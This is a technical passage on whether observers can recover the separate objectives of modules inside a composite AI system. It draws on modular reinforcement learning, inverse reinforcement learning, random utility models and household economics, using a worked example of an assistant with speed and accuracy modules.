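A log can show which module made a purchase only if the modules make separate purchases. In modular reinforcement learning, several modules share one set of controls, so each action is the joint result of all their preferences. Each module learns from its own reward and estimates the total reward it can expect from each available action. The system then acts on the sum of these estimates.

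In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) use the example of a rabbit that must find food and avoid a wolf on a five-by-five grid. A single learner would have to learn 15,625 arrangements of rabbit, food and wolf. If one module handles the food and another handles the wolf, each has only 625 arrangements to learn, because it tracks the rabbit and just one of the other two.

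With N modules, the summed value of action a in situation s is

Q(s,a) = w₁Q₁(s₁,a) + … + w_N Q_N(s_N,a).

Here Q_n is module n's estimate, w_n is its weight, and s_n is the part of the situation that it responds to. Researchers who want to infer the modules' rewards usually assume that the system chooses by a softmax rule,

P(a|s) = exp(ηQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(ηQ(s,b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and a larger η means that the system picks the highest-valued action more consistently. Adding values before a softmax is a form of logarithmic pooling, so without further assumptions an observer can divide the total among the modules in infinitely many ways.

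### What the sum hides

As in the household model, halving a module's weight and doubling its reward changes nothing observable, because behaviour depends only on the product ηw_nQ_n. An analyst can choose between these equivalent descriptions by convention, for example by making the weights sum to one and giving every module's reward the same maximum.

The modules' inferred objectives are ambiguous in another way, because adding any function g(s,a) to w₁Q₁ and subtracting it from w₂Q₂ leaves the total unchanged. An observer could therefore attribute the assistant's whole tendency to check drafts to the speed module and none of it to the accuracy module.

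This transfer is limited to a fixed bonus for each action if each module responds only to its own feature of the situation and the observer sees every combination of the features. The function g can't vary with s₂ because Q₁ depends only on s₁, and it can't vary with s₁ because Q₂ depends only on s₂. A module-specific feature therefore plays the same role as an exclusive good in the household model.

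### An example in log-odds

Suppose the assistant can either check a draft or send it. The accuracy module responds only to whether the draft contains a calculation, and the speed module only to whether the user marked the question as urgent. The log-odds of checking, log(P(check)/P(send)), equal η times the difference between the modules' summed value for checking and their summed value for sending.

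| Calculation | Urgent | Drafts checked | Log-odds of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50% | 0 |
| Yes | No | 73% | 1 |
| No | Yes | 12% | −2 |
| Yes | Yes | 27% | −1 |

A calculation adds 1 to the log-odds and urgency subtracts 2. If a module contributes nothing when its feature is absent, these figures are the two modules' contributions. (Without that convention, the modules might contribute 5 and −5 to every choice, which would cancel.)

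The last row tests whether the contributions add up, and they do, because 1 − 2 = −1. If the assistant had checked half of the urgent drafts that contained calculations, the log-odds would have been 0 and this model would not have fit. The test has to use log-odds, because adding the changes in percentages would predict 35 per cent for the last row instead of 27.

Suppose that calculations and urgency always appear together. The observer learns only that their total effect is −1, which could come from 1 and −2, from 3 and −4, or from 0 and −1. The observer can't tell which pair is correct from more data of the same kind. However, the features don't have to be statistically independent for the observer to separate their effects. If urgent questions with calculations are rare but do occur, the observer needs a longer record.

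Passing the test doesn't show that the assistant has two modules, because a sum with fixed weights behaves like a single optimiser. If there are two modules and each responds to its own feature, the observer learns how much each one contributes. Failing the test could mean that one module responds to both features or that the weights change between situations.

### From values to rewards

These contributions are action values, which include expected future rewards. To infer a module's reward from them, an analyst has to know what they assume will happen next, including what will control the system's later actions. Some modules learn from the actions that the whole system takes. Others learn as if the action they rate highest will always be taken. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) calls this an illusion of control. The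 same action values imply different rewards in the two cases.

Each module's reward also has one free number per state, as a single optimiser's reward does. If the policy changes over time, as in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward has one for each state at each step.

Researchers therefore restrict the form of the values. In a study of people walking through a virtual room, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, assume that an object at distance d contributes

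Q_n = r_n γ_n^d,

where r_n is the module's reward for reaching the object (negative for an obstacle) and γ_n is its discount factor.

This makes it possible to separate the reward from the discount factor if the walker meets objects at different distances. With η = 1 and a target two steps away, stepping towards the target is better than stepping away by r(γ − γ³). This difference is 0.75 for a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.5, but also for a reward of about 4.4 and a discount factor of 0.9. When the target is four steps away, the difference is about 0.19 for the first pair and 0.61 for the second, so the walker's choices at that distance can be used to distinguish the two pairs.

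### Tests on a simulated walker and on people

Rothkopf and Ballard (2013) introduced the first modular IRL algorithm in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*. They wanted to explain human navigation, but their data came from a simulated avatar. The simulation is an advantage for studying composite AI systems because the avatar actually added the values of three modules, and the researchers knew the true weights.

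The avatar walked along a path, approached targets and avoided obstacles, with one module for each task. Rothkopf and Ballard computed each module's action values in advance for a reward of 1, which left only three weights to estimate. They required these weights to sum to one. They simulated 100 layouts for every combination of weights on a grid with steps of 0.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was below 0.15 for almost all combinations. When the walkway held fewer than about 20 targets or obstacles, the avatar met too few of them and the estimates were far from the true weights.

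These results are less convincing because the algorithm includes a penalty that favours weights of zero, and because the researchers set the penalty's strength by finding the value that brought the estimates closest to the true weights. An analyst who didn't know the true weights couldn't do this.

The paper's likelihood also applies a separate softmax to each module's values, as if that module had chosen every action alone. In the drafting example, the assistant checks 73 per cent of calculations when the question isn't urgent and 27 per cent when it is. If the two cases are equally common, the average is 50 per cent, and fitting each module separately without the constraint on the weights would put the accuracy module's contribution at 0 instead of 1 and the speed module's at about −1.4 instead of −2.

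Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the softmax to the sum. For a walk of T steps, their likelihood is

L = Π_t exp(ηQ(s_t,a_t)) / Σ_b exp(ηQ(s_t,b)),

where the product runs over the steps and Q adds the values of every path marker, target and obstacle. They estimated a reward and a discount factor for each of three modules.

Twenty-five undergraduates wearing virtual reality headsets walked around a room of 8.5 by 7.3 metres. The researchers asked them to follow a path, to follow it and avoid obstacles, to follow it and collect targets, or to do all three. Everyone walked four trials under each instruction, with a new layout each time. The researchers fitted the model to three trials and predicted the direction of each step in the fourth. The table gives the average error in degrees. Random guessing would give about 90.

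| Model | Path only | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, rewards and discount factors estimated | 17.9 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.7 |
| Modular, only discount factors estimated | 17.7 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Modular, only rewards estimated (discount factor 0.99) | 18.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 31.6 |
| Non-modular IRL | 53.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 | 51.1 |

The modular models clearly predict better, but the non-modular one had to learn about far more situations from roughly 300 steps. The gap shows that the modular assumptions reduce the amount of data needed, but it is weaker evidence that people have such modules.

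Accurate prediction also doesn't show that the estimated rewards are right. The model in the second row gave every module a reward of 1, −1 or 0 according to the instructions, and its error was never more than about 3 degrees above that of the full model. Rawat and Rust report a related 2004 result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. An imitator that matches the expert's expected feature totals, discounted over time, earns as much reward as the expert, but the match doesn't uniquely determine the weights.

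Better evidence comes from combining estimates across tasks. Zhang and colleagues took the obstacle reward from the task without target collection and the target reward from the task without obstacle avoidance, and averaged the path rewards from the two tasks. After rescaling, the combined rewards were 0.18 for targets, 0.42 for obstacles and 0.41 for the path, compared with 0.18, 0.42 and 0.40 when estimated from the task with all three goals. The discount factors matched almost as well. Although these are averages over all 25 people, and the rewards for objects that the instructions didn't mention were not stable, the match could easily have failed.

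In both studies, the researchers chose the modules in advance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the assumption that people add the modules' values still needs testing. Their algorithm can drop a module by setting its reward to zero, but it can't find one that the researchers left out.

Different discount factors could in principle reveal that a system has more than one optimiser. Suppose one module, with a discount factor of 0.5, can get a reward of 1 now, and another, with a discount factor of 0.9, can get a reward of 1 a step later. The rewards are worth 1 and 0.9, so the system takes the immediate one. One step earlier they were worth 0.5 and 0.81, and the system would have committed to the later one. A single optimiser with a constant discount factor never reverses its preference like this, though one whose discount factor depends on the length of the delay might. The navigation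 study did not test for such reversals.

### Modules with no common scale

Adding values makes sense only if a unit of value means the same in every module. This is hard to guarantee when different people write or train the modules. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argue that no rule for combining modules can avoid the problem without giving up something else that designers want. Simpkins and Isbell list the five properties that can't all hold when there are three or more actions:

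- The rule works for any set of modules.
- If every module prefers one action, the system takes it.
- The choice between two actions doesn't depend on which other actions are available.
- Multiplying one module's values by a positive number doesn't change the choice.
- No single module always gets its way.

The argument applies Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule for three or more options can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting similar conditions. Here the voters are modules and the candidates are actions. If rescaling a module's values can't change the result, the rule can't compare the strength of preferences across modules, so it can use little more than their rankings.

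A weighted sum lacks the fourth property. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's reward by ten, the rabbit that added its modules' values settled at a lower score, measured by food eaten and wolves avoided. They replaced the sum with Arbi-Q, an arbitrator that has its own reward and learns which module to put in charge in each situation, and the same change did not lower the rabbit's score. Arbi-Q lacks the fifth property if the arbitrator counts as a module.

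Gupta and colleagues object that putting one module in charge misses compromise actions that suit every module reasonably well. Their arbitrator still adds the modules' values together, but it learns weights that vary with the situation, again from a reward for the whole system. Harsanyi's theorem supports fixed weights when the parties agree on the probabilities of outcomes. In that case, according to *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

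The modules' contributions can't be compared with one another, just as the decision weights of household members can't. Urgency moves the assistant's log-odds twice as far as a calculation does, but perhaps only because the speed module's author used larger numbers. Under Arbi-Q, the sizes of the modules' rewards don't affect behaviour once the modules have learned, because only each module's highest-valued action matters.

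Weights that vary with the situation are a bigger problem because they undermine the additivity test. Suppose an arbitrator halves the speed module's weight whenever an urgent question involves a calculation. The log-odds in the last row of the table become 1 − 1 = 0, although neither module's values have changed. An observer who didn't know about the arbitrator might conclude that one of the modules responds to both features.

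### Recovering several rewards at once

Some recent methods try to learn the parts from data instead of fixing them by hand. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes behaviour as a mixture of "motifs", several of which can be active at once. The method learns motifs φ(s,a) from how actions change the situation, then finds the weights u that make φ(s,a)·u match the action values behind the observed choices. From these it calculates a reward for each task. In a simulated three-by-three grid with nine tasks, the recovered rewards correlated at 0.96 with the true ones.

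The method was also applied to a thirsty mouse in a maze, but another algorithm had already sorted the mouse's movements into seeking water, seeking home and exploring, so the method didn't have to discover those three aims. The motifs also aren't separate optimisers. If two motifs are replaced with their sum and difference, and the weights are adjusted to match, the action values stay the same. Accurate rewards for whole tasks therefore don't guarantee that the motifs correspond to real parts.

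Other researchers ask people to compare whole courses of action. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025), each option has a list of rewards, one per objective, and a hidden set of weights determines which option the person tends to prefer. The paper calls the possible weightings "Pareto-identifiable" if, with enough comparisons, every weighting in the estimate is close to a true one. This requirement is weak, because an estimate that contained only one of the true weightings would meet it.

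When a judge adds the values of different objectives together, an ordinary comparison of two options reveals only the difference in their totals. The judge prefers one answer to another by 2 whether it is better by 3 on speed and worse by 1 on accuracy, or better by 1 on each. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, also let the judge reply that two options are equivalent or incomparable. In their model, the judge is more likely to reply "incomparable" when the gains and losses on different objectives are further apart.

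With two objectives, an analyst who knows how sensitive the judge is to conflict can recover both numbers from the total and the spread. A total of 2 and a gap of 4 must come from 3 and −1, although the replies don't show which number belongs to speed. With three objectives, the total and the spread are not enough. Differences of 3, −1 and 0 have the same total and spread as differences of about 2, 1.73 and −1.73, and an analyst can rotate the objectives in this way across all the options without changing any reply probability.

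Drago and colleagues also assume that the number of objectives is known. They note that finding the smallest number that fits a given set of comparisons is computationally intractable in general. Their judge is a person, so the model applies to a composite system only by analogy, and the system would have to report conflicts between its modules instead of always settling them.

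## Can objectives be recovered when the components take turns?

When a router hands each input to a single component, that component's preferences alone determine the output, so the components' values don't need a common scale. But an observer without the router's log doesn't know which component made which choice, and so has to sort the choices by component and infer the objectives at the same time.

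### How many rankings does a record need?

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) let the choice of component depend on the menu in any way. Each component has a strict ranking of the options. A set of rankings explains a record of choices if, for every menu, at least one ranking puts the chosen option above everything else on the menu.

The assistant described earlier chose a medium answer from the full menu and from medium and long, but a short answer from short and medium and from short and long. No single ranking fits these choices, but two rankings together do. Medium > short > long explains every choice except the one between short and medium, which long > short > medium explains. The pair medium > long > short and short > long > medium fits just as well.

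One component in the original pair ranks long answers first, although the assistant never gives one. The speed and accuracy modules produced this record by adding rescaled ratings. They could not have produced it by taking turns, because neither ranks the medium answer first.

Kalai and his co-authors prove that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any record of choices among N options. They take an option b that was not chosen from the full menu and give every other option its own ranking, with that option first and b second. If the system chose something other than b, the ranking headed by that option explains the choice. If the system chose b, some other option must have been missing from the menu, and the ranking headed by the missing option ranks b highest among the options on the menu.

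With ten possible answers, nine rankings are therefore enough to explain anything the assistant could do. This is far fewer than Ambrus and Rozen's bound of about 5,000 components because the router can pick whichever ranking fits. That freedom also makes the explanation of little use. No record of the assistant's choices could contradict it, and it barely restricts the choice from a new menu, since it leaves open which ranking the router will use.

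It would be more informative to find that a few rankings are enough. Kalai and his co-authors show that when N is large, almost all possible records need the full N − 1 rankings. For 20 options, their proof implies that 18 or fewer rankings can explain less than 0.2 per cent of possible records. If two rankings explained the assistant's choices from every menu drawn from 20 answers, this would be very unlikely to have happened by chance.

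Even so, the smallest number of rankings that fits can differ from the number of components, so it is useful only to someone who already knows that the components take turns. Suppose one module always favours the shortest answer and another the longest, and the assistant gives the answer of median length as a compromise. With 100 possible lengths, explaining this by turn-taking requires at least 41 rankings. Kalai and colleagues say that two opposed considerations, balanced on every menu, may explain such choices better.

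They also concede that a convincing explanation needs a simple account of when each ranking applies. In a standard example, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs (perhaps because frog's legs suggest a good kitchen). Two rankings explain this, and which one applies depends only on whether frog's legs are on the menu. A router that sends urgent questions to one module and the rest to another would be just as easy to describe.

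### Fishburn's example

A router may instead pick components at random, with fixed probabilities that don't depend on the menu. Economists call this a random utility model. Each time, the system draws a ranking and takes the best available option, and the observer records how often it chooses each option from each menu. Under this model, adding an option to the menu can never make another option more popular. The choices of short, medium and long answers don't fit the model, because adding the long answer raised the frequency of medium from zero to 100 per cent.

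With three or fewer options, the frequencies also determine how common each ranking is, as Turansick (2021) recounts in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*. With four, they may not. Peter Fishburn gave the standard example in 1998. Suppose the assistant can handle a question in four ways:

- a: a quick search
- b: a thorough search
- c: a brief answer from memory
- d: a long answer from memory

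Two possible systems each use a pair of modules, and each module handles half of the questions at random:

| | One module | The other module |
|---|---|---|
| Matched system | a > b > c > d | b > a > d > c |
| Crossed system | a > b > d > c | b > a > c > d |

In the matched system, one module prefers quick searches and short answers, and the other prefers laborious searches and long answers. In the crossed system, the module that prefers quick searches also prefers long answers.

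All four modules prefer either kind of search to answering from memory. If only one kind of search is available, both systems always choose it. If both kinds are available, each system chooses each kind half the time. If neither is available, each system gives brief and long answers equally often. The two systems therefore have the same choice frequencies on every menu, so we cannot tell them apart from this data, however much we collect.

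The frequencies show how often a beats b and how often c beats d, but not whether the same module prefers both a and c. Since the two systems have no module in common, an observer can't even tell which rankings are present. Turansick shows that this ambiguity arises whenever a mixture contains two rankings that agree on which options form the top group but order both that group and the remaining options differently. He also proves that an observer with data on every menu can identify the list of rankings only if they can also identify the rankings' shares.

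Even an analyst who knew that all four modules existed could not work out how often the router used each one. *Identification in Stochastic Choice* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2026) gives an example with the same four rankings. Suppose the router uses each of the matched modules 25 per cent of the time, a > b > d > c 37.5 per cent, and b > a > c > d 12.5 per cent. The choice frequencies stay the same if we lower the shares of both modules in one row of the table by some amount and raise the shares of both modules in the other row by the same amount. The share of a > b > d > c could therefore be anything from 25 to 62.5 per cent. If the analyst knew that any one of the four modules was absent, the frequencies would determine the other three shares.

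Caradonna and Turansick prove that a series of such exchanges connects any two mixtures with the same frequencies, so an analyst can calculate exact bounds on each share. They also propose a rule that uses a natural order of the options, such as their cost, to always select exactly one of these mixtures. The selected mixture need not be the true one. In their example, the rule gives 62.5 per cent to a > b > d > c, 37.5 per cent to b > a > c > d and nothing to the other two rankings, although all four were present.

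Ruling out some rankings in advance becomes a stronger assumption as the number of options grows. Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that the fraction of possible rankings that an identified model can allow rapidly approaches zero.

### Information that separates the components

Suppose the router assigns a whole session to one module, and during the session the assistant chooses once between the two searches and once between the two answers from memory. A quick search always goes with a brief answer in the matched system and with a long answer in the crossed system, so a single session is enough to tell them apart. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues) likewise lists panel data, which follow the same consumer over time, among the ways to identify a mixture fully.

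The observer needs a record of the whole run, because Caradonna and Turansick show that a mixture can remain unidentified if the data show only how each choice depends on the one before. For example, if every module lists its sources between the search and the answer from memory, a log of consecutive pairs of choices does not link the search to the answer, which are the two informative choices.

A router log records which module handled each question, so an analyst can study each module separately, but only on the questions it received. If the router always gives the speed module a search tool, the analyst can't tell from the log whether that module prefers brief or long answers when it works from memory.

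**Restrictions on the objectives.** Suppose each module maximises expected utility. Let a wrong answer be worth 0 and a fast, correct answer be worth 1 to both modules. A slow, correct answer is worth 0.3 to the speed module and 0.8 to the accuracy module. An experimenter offers each module a choice between a slow, correct answer for certain and a gamble that gives a fast, correct answer with probability t and a wrong answer otherwise. A module takes the gamble if t is greater than what the slow answer is worth to it.

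Suppose the router uses the speed module for 40 per cent of questions, whatever the odds. The assistant then never gambles when t is below 0.3, gambles 40 per cent of the time when t is between 0.3 and 0.8, and always gambles when t is higher. An observer can infer the modules' utilities from the values of t at which the two jumps in this rate occur, and the routing shares from the size of the jumps.

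Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choices among gambles identify any mixture of expected-utility maximisers. A proof in Lin's *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) generalises the calculation above. With more outcomes, choices among suitable gambles reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities, and together these determine the utilities' joint distribution.

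Lin then relaxes the expected-utility assumption. The mixture is still identified if each component also has its own degree of aversion to disappointment. Under another variant, weighted expected utility, it is identified with three prizes but not with four or more. Lin concludes that neither a small number of parameters nor closeness to expected utility guarantees identification.

Another restriction is that the components can be ordered, say from least to most thorough, so that if one prefers the more thorough of two options, every later one does too. Of the two systems, only the matched one satisfies this restriction, so an analyst who assumed it would infer the matched system. Without that assumption, the behaviour would not rule out the crossed system.

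Suppose an engineer changes a setting that alters the routing, and the frequency of quick searches rises from 50 to 70 per cent when both searches are available. If the frequency of brief answers also rises to 70 per cent when only c and d are available, the behaviour fits the matched system. In the crossed system, the frequency of brief answers would have fallen to 30 per cent.

This requires that the setting didn't change the modules' objectives, just as a distribution factor in the household model doesn't change the members' preferences. It also requires a limit on the number of modules, because a router that used all four, with shares of 50 and 10 per cent for the matched modules and 20 per cent for each crossed one, would produce the same new frequencies.

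### Inverse reinforcement learning with multiple intentions

In a sequential environment, the record consists of trajectories, which are runs of situations and actions. Inverse reinforcement learning with multiple intentions assumes that one of several reward functions produced each trajectory, but that nobody has labelled which. According to *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Babes and colleagues treated this as a clustering problem in 2011. Their method, expectation maximisation (EM), starts with a guess at K reward functions and their shares, and then repeats two steps:

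1. Calculate the probability z_ik that trajectory τ_i came from reward R_k, given the current share ρ_k of each reward:

 z_ik = ρ_k P(τ_i|R_k) / Σ_j ρ_j P(τ_i|R_j).

2. Refit each reward to all the trajectories, weighted by these probabilities, and update the shares.

Suppose one module checks 80 per cent of drafts, another checks 20 per cent, and each handles half of the sessions. If the assistant checks four of the five drafts in a session, the session is 64 times as likely to have come from the module that checks more often. EM therefore assigns the session to that module with a probability of about 98 per cent. After a single checked draft, the probability would be 80 per cent.

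Runs also help an observer work out how each module behaves. An observer who knows that the two modules are equally common, but sees only single drafts, learns only that the assistant checks half of them. That is consistent with checking rates of 80 and 20 per cent, but also with 60 and 40. In sessions of two drafts, the assistant checks both 34 per cent of the time if the rates are 80 and 20, and 26 per cent if they are 60 and 40. If the observer doesn't know how common each module is, sessions need at least three drafts, because sessions of two provide only two independent frequencies and there are three unknowns (the two rates and one module's share).

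EM can settle on a poor answer if it starts from a poor guess. To get a better starting guess, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021, *LiMIIRL*) first cluster the trajectories by their observable features. They prove that this gives near-optimal rewards if the behaviours are distinct enough, and it significantly improved the clustering in a test problem. They also found distinct driving styles in GPS records, although the drivers' true rewards are unknown.

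The original EM method needs the number of intentions as an input, while later methods estimate it. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a 2012 method by Choi and Kim that uses a Dirichlet process. Under this kind of model, a trajectory can start a new cluster or join an existing one, and it is more likely to join a larger cluster than a smaller one. The number of clusters depends on the data and on a prior assumption about how readily new ones form.

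*Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) applies the idea to a radar that divides its time among tasks with different rewards. The method starts with many reward functions and merges those that lead to similar behaviour.

Merging in this way gives the number of distinguishable behaviours, which may differ from the number of components. Two modules with different objectives can end up in one cluster if they behave alike in the recorded environment, and a single module that treats two kinds of question differently might be split into two. The reward within each cluster is still as ambiguous as that of any single optimiser. Most of these methods also work only when the environment has a small number of discrete states. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning* cites a study of students that used 17 discrete features.

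### What recent models have recovered

The problem is easier if the analyst already knows what every component would do. In *A Random Rule Model*, Seror (2026) uses a library of twelve fixed decision rules to explain choices between two lotteries. Each rule recommends one of the lotteries or abstains. A gate, which works like a random router, weights the rules according to features of the menu, such as how complex the trade-off is.

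Seror proves that the weights are identified if the rules disagree in enough different ways. Suppose three rules have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on menus with the same features. If only the 0.5 rule recommends the left lottery, people choose it 50 per cent of the time. If the 0.3 rule also recommends it on another of these menus, they choose it 80 per cent of the time. The difference of 30 percentage points gives the 0.3 rule's weight. Repeating this for menus with other features shows how the gate changes the weights.

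Seror fitted the model to thousands of lottery choices that people made. Its mean squared prediction error was 0.0117, compared with 0.0222 for a neural version of expected utility and 0.0114 for the best benchmark, which is more flexible. The model also transferred well to an independent dataset, while the benchmark's performance fell sharply. About half the weight went to rules that represent inattention. But nobody knows which procedures these people used, so the results show that the model predicts well but don't test whether the weights are right. The rules are also not objectives, because many are shortcuts that need not maximise anything.

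Objectives recovered from a simulated population can be checked against a known answer. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) models how people would allocate scarce humanitarian aid. The model has eight "experts", each a list of weights on seven ethical criteria, and a gate that combines them according to the participant's context. Nowak generated 5.6 million synthetic sessions with planted moral types and biases, and trained the model on 98 million usable choices without showing it those types or biases.

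The model passed all sixteen checks that Nowak specified in advance, although he reports that two are weaker than their titles suggest. It ranked the seven criteria in the correct order. It recovered the hidden groups less completely, scoring 0.671 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Nowak withholds the planted and recovered values for each expert until an embargo ends in 2030, so outsiders can't yet check whether any expert's tastes match those of a planted group. The model has also not been trained on real data, which will be much scarcer. The planned study expects several thousand comparisons in each stratum, but one part of the model alone has 2,353 weights, which would require about 118,000 observations by a rule of thumb that Nowak cites.

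In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) report a test with language models as components. They create agents by giving a language model many different profiles, then choose a weighted set of agents whose combined answers match a population's survey results. In simulations where a known set of agents produced the target results, their method could recover that set from a large pool of candidates. The test was favourable because the true agents were in the pool and the researchers could see how each candidate answered. They note that, for real populations, more than one set of agents may match the same results.

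### Experts that may have no objective

Nowak's experts have objectives by design, because each one scores the options according to its own weights. In a mixture-of-experts language model, by contrast, an expert is a block of parameters inside the network. A router typically sends each token to a few blocks, adds their weighted outputs and passes the result to the next layer.

Such a block produces a list of numbers that later layers transform, rather than choosing between answers, and ordinary training adjusts all the blocks together to improve the whole model's predictions. A block that the router uses mainly for legal text may therefore have a specialised function without preferring any legal outcome. An analyst could fit a reward to the model's behaviour on the tokens sent to that block, but those tokens also pass through many other parts of the network, so the reward would not describe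 the block alone.

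## What goes wrong when components share no budget or no common aim?

In an earlier example, two readings of the assistant's bill were enough to infer how the speed module (A) and the accuracy module (B) each use tokens. That inference assumed that the bill covers all of the modules' spending, that the listed prices apply to both, that they divide the budget efficiently, and that choices attributed to one objective really come from a single objective. When such an assumption is false, the calculation often still returns a believable answer.

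### A hidden budget

In the example, module A spends a fraction a = 0.6 of its tokens on workers, module B spends a fraction b = 0.4 of its tokens on checks, and both spend the rest on searches. Suppose the official budget is 100 units and module B also has 20 units that the observer doesn't know about, perhaps free calls on a separate account.

| | A's tokens | B's tokens, with the hidden 20 | Spent on workers | Spent on checks |
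|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 50 | 70 | 30 | 28 |
| Priority of speed raised | 75 | 45 | 45 | 18 |

The observer divides the last two columns by 100 and solves

0.30/a + 0.28/b = 1
0.45/a + 0.18/b = 1.

The solution is a = 0.72 and b = 0.48. Both values are possible fractions, and the observer can't detect an error from the two readings. But the observer now underestimates the weight that both modules give to searches.

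A third reading, which would normally test the model, doesn't help here. The modules actually spend 120 units, so every reading satisfies s₁/0.6 + s₂/0.4 = 1.2, where s₁ and s₂ are the shares for workers and checks. Dividing by 1.2 gives s₁/0.72 + s₂/0.48 = 1, so the wrong values, 0.72 and 0.48, will fit every further reading perfectly as long as both budgets stay the same size.

The observer can detect the error by measuring all spending. The wrong values predict that searches take 42 units at the original setting, but searches actually take 62, which brings the total to 120.

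An observer who can't meter the searches could change the official budget. If it doubles to 200 and the hidden allowance stays at 20, the same pair of readings gives a = 0.66 and b = 0.44. This shift in the estimates suggests a hidden allowance, though it could also mean that the modules don't spend fixed fractions of their tokens. A very large hidden allowance would be easier to detect, because anything above about 67 units on an official budget of 100 pushes the estimate of a above 1.

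### Different prices for different components

Components of one system often pay different prices, as the agents in *MeterRouter* do. Suppose module B has no hidden budget but pays half the listed price for a check. The observer counts the checks and values them at the listed price, so module B appears to spend 40 units on checks instead of 20, and 20 instead of 10 after the priority change. The readings become (0.30, 0.40) and (0.45, 0.20), which give a = 0.6 and b = 0.8. The estimate for module A is correct, but module B appears to spend twice its true fraction on checks.

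Full metering also reveals this error. At listed prices, the assistant's purchases total 120 units at the original setting and 110 after the priority change. A fixed hidden allowance would have produced the same excess both times, but the excess shrank along with module B's share of the budget, which suggests a discount.

Price differences can also make the outcome inefficient. Suppose both modules use workers and searches. A worker has a price of one unit for each module, but a search has a price of one unit for module A and two for module B. If each module has spent its tokens in its own best way, module A would be about as well off after swapping a little search use for the same amount of worker use, while module B would still gain by exchanging almost twice as much worker use for that search use. Both could therefore gain by trading at a rate in between. Afriat's test can still check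 each module separately, provided the observer uses the prices that module faced.

Shared resources create a similar problem even when the provider charges every module the same price. Suppose search results go into a memory that both modules read. Buying one more search is then efficient if the amounts the two modules would give up for it total at least its price. An efficient system therefore behaves as if each module paid only part of the price, although no bill lists these parts. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2010), in *Revealed preference analysis of noncooperative household consumption*, explain that one can test whether a household is efficient by looking for such personal prices, known as Lindahl prices, under which each member's choices satisfy GARP.

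### Modules that pay for themselves

Economists also model households whose members don't cooperate. Each member has an income and decides how to split it between private goods and a good that everyone in the household uses. The model predicts a Nash equilibrium, in which no member could do better by changing only their own spending.

Suppose modules A and B each have 6,000 tokens, and searches by either module benefit both. Each module's objective is the two modules' total spending on searches multiplied by its spending on its own tool (workers for module A, checks for module B), with both amounts in thousands of tokens. In equilibrium, each module spends 4,000 tokens on its own tool and 2,000 on searches, and scores 4 × 4 = 16. If both spent 3,000 on searches, each would score 6 × 3 = 18. But if only one module raised its search spending to 3,000, it would score 5 × 3 = 15.

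Here, a priority setting that shifts tokens between modules may have no effect on spending, although the efficient model treats it as a useful source of information. Suppose module A has 7,000 tokens and puts 3,000 into searches, while module B has 5,000 and puts in 1,000. Searches receive 4,000 tokens and each module has 4,000 left, so each tool still receives 4,000. This division stays the same as long as each module has at least 4,000 tokens. Because moving tokens between the modules makes no difference, an observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the assistant has a single objective.

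If module A has more than 8,000 of the 12,000 tokens, module B stops spending tokens on searches. The split between the modules then affects the totals spent on workers, checks and searches again, but its effect is hard to interpret. With 9,000 tokens, module A spends 4,500 on workers and 4,500 on searches, and module B spends its 3,000 on checks. This is inefficient, since both modules would be better off with 4,000 spent on workers, 2,700 on checks and 5,300 on searches. But the same totals would be efficient if module B had no use for searches.

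Naidoo (2014) uses an example like this in *The Power of Tests for Pareto Efficiency Within the Family* to show that free-riding can look exactly like indifference. Both explanations predict the same behaviour at every division of income where only one member contributes. Naidoo also proves that if relative prices never change, no test based on a household's total purchases can both reject every inefficient household and accept every efficient one.

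Uncooperative households can pass some of the tests used to support the efficient model, which weakens that evidence. Of the 20 household studies that Naidoo lists, 13 favour efficiency, and 11 of those tested whether all distribution factors change purchases in the same proportions. Uncooperative households pass this test because distribution factors affect their purchases only through the division of income. Even the rank-one condition on price responses, which data on couples did not reject, holds for some uncooperative households. Naidoo cites a proof by Lechene and Preston that it holds when the members' preferences among private goods don't depend on the amount of the shared good.

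### What can still separate free-riding from efficiency

Chiappori and Naidoo, in *The Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households*, prove that when prices don't change, any purchases that fit the uncooperative model also fit some efficient model, but some purchases fit only an efficient model. Such data can therefore rule out free-riding, but they can't rule out efficiency while leaving free-riding possible.

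In the example, when module A supplies all the tokens for searches, the number of tokens used on searches shows how many module A has. Any two records that use the same number of tokens on searches must then use the same number on workers, whatever the total budget. If searches use 4,500 tokens in two records but workers use 4,500 in one and 3,500 in the other, module A cannot have supplied all the search tokens from its own share. An efficient assistant could produce both records, because module B's preferences would also affect how many tokens the assistant uses on searches.

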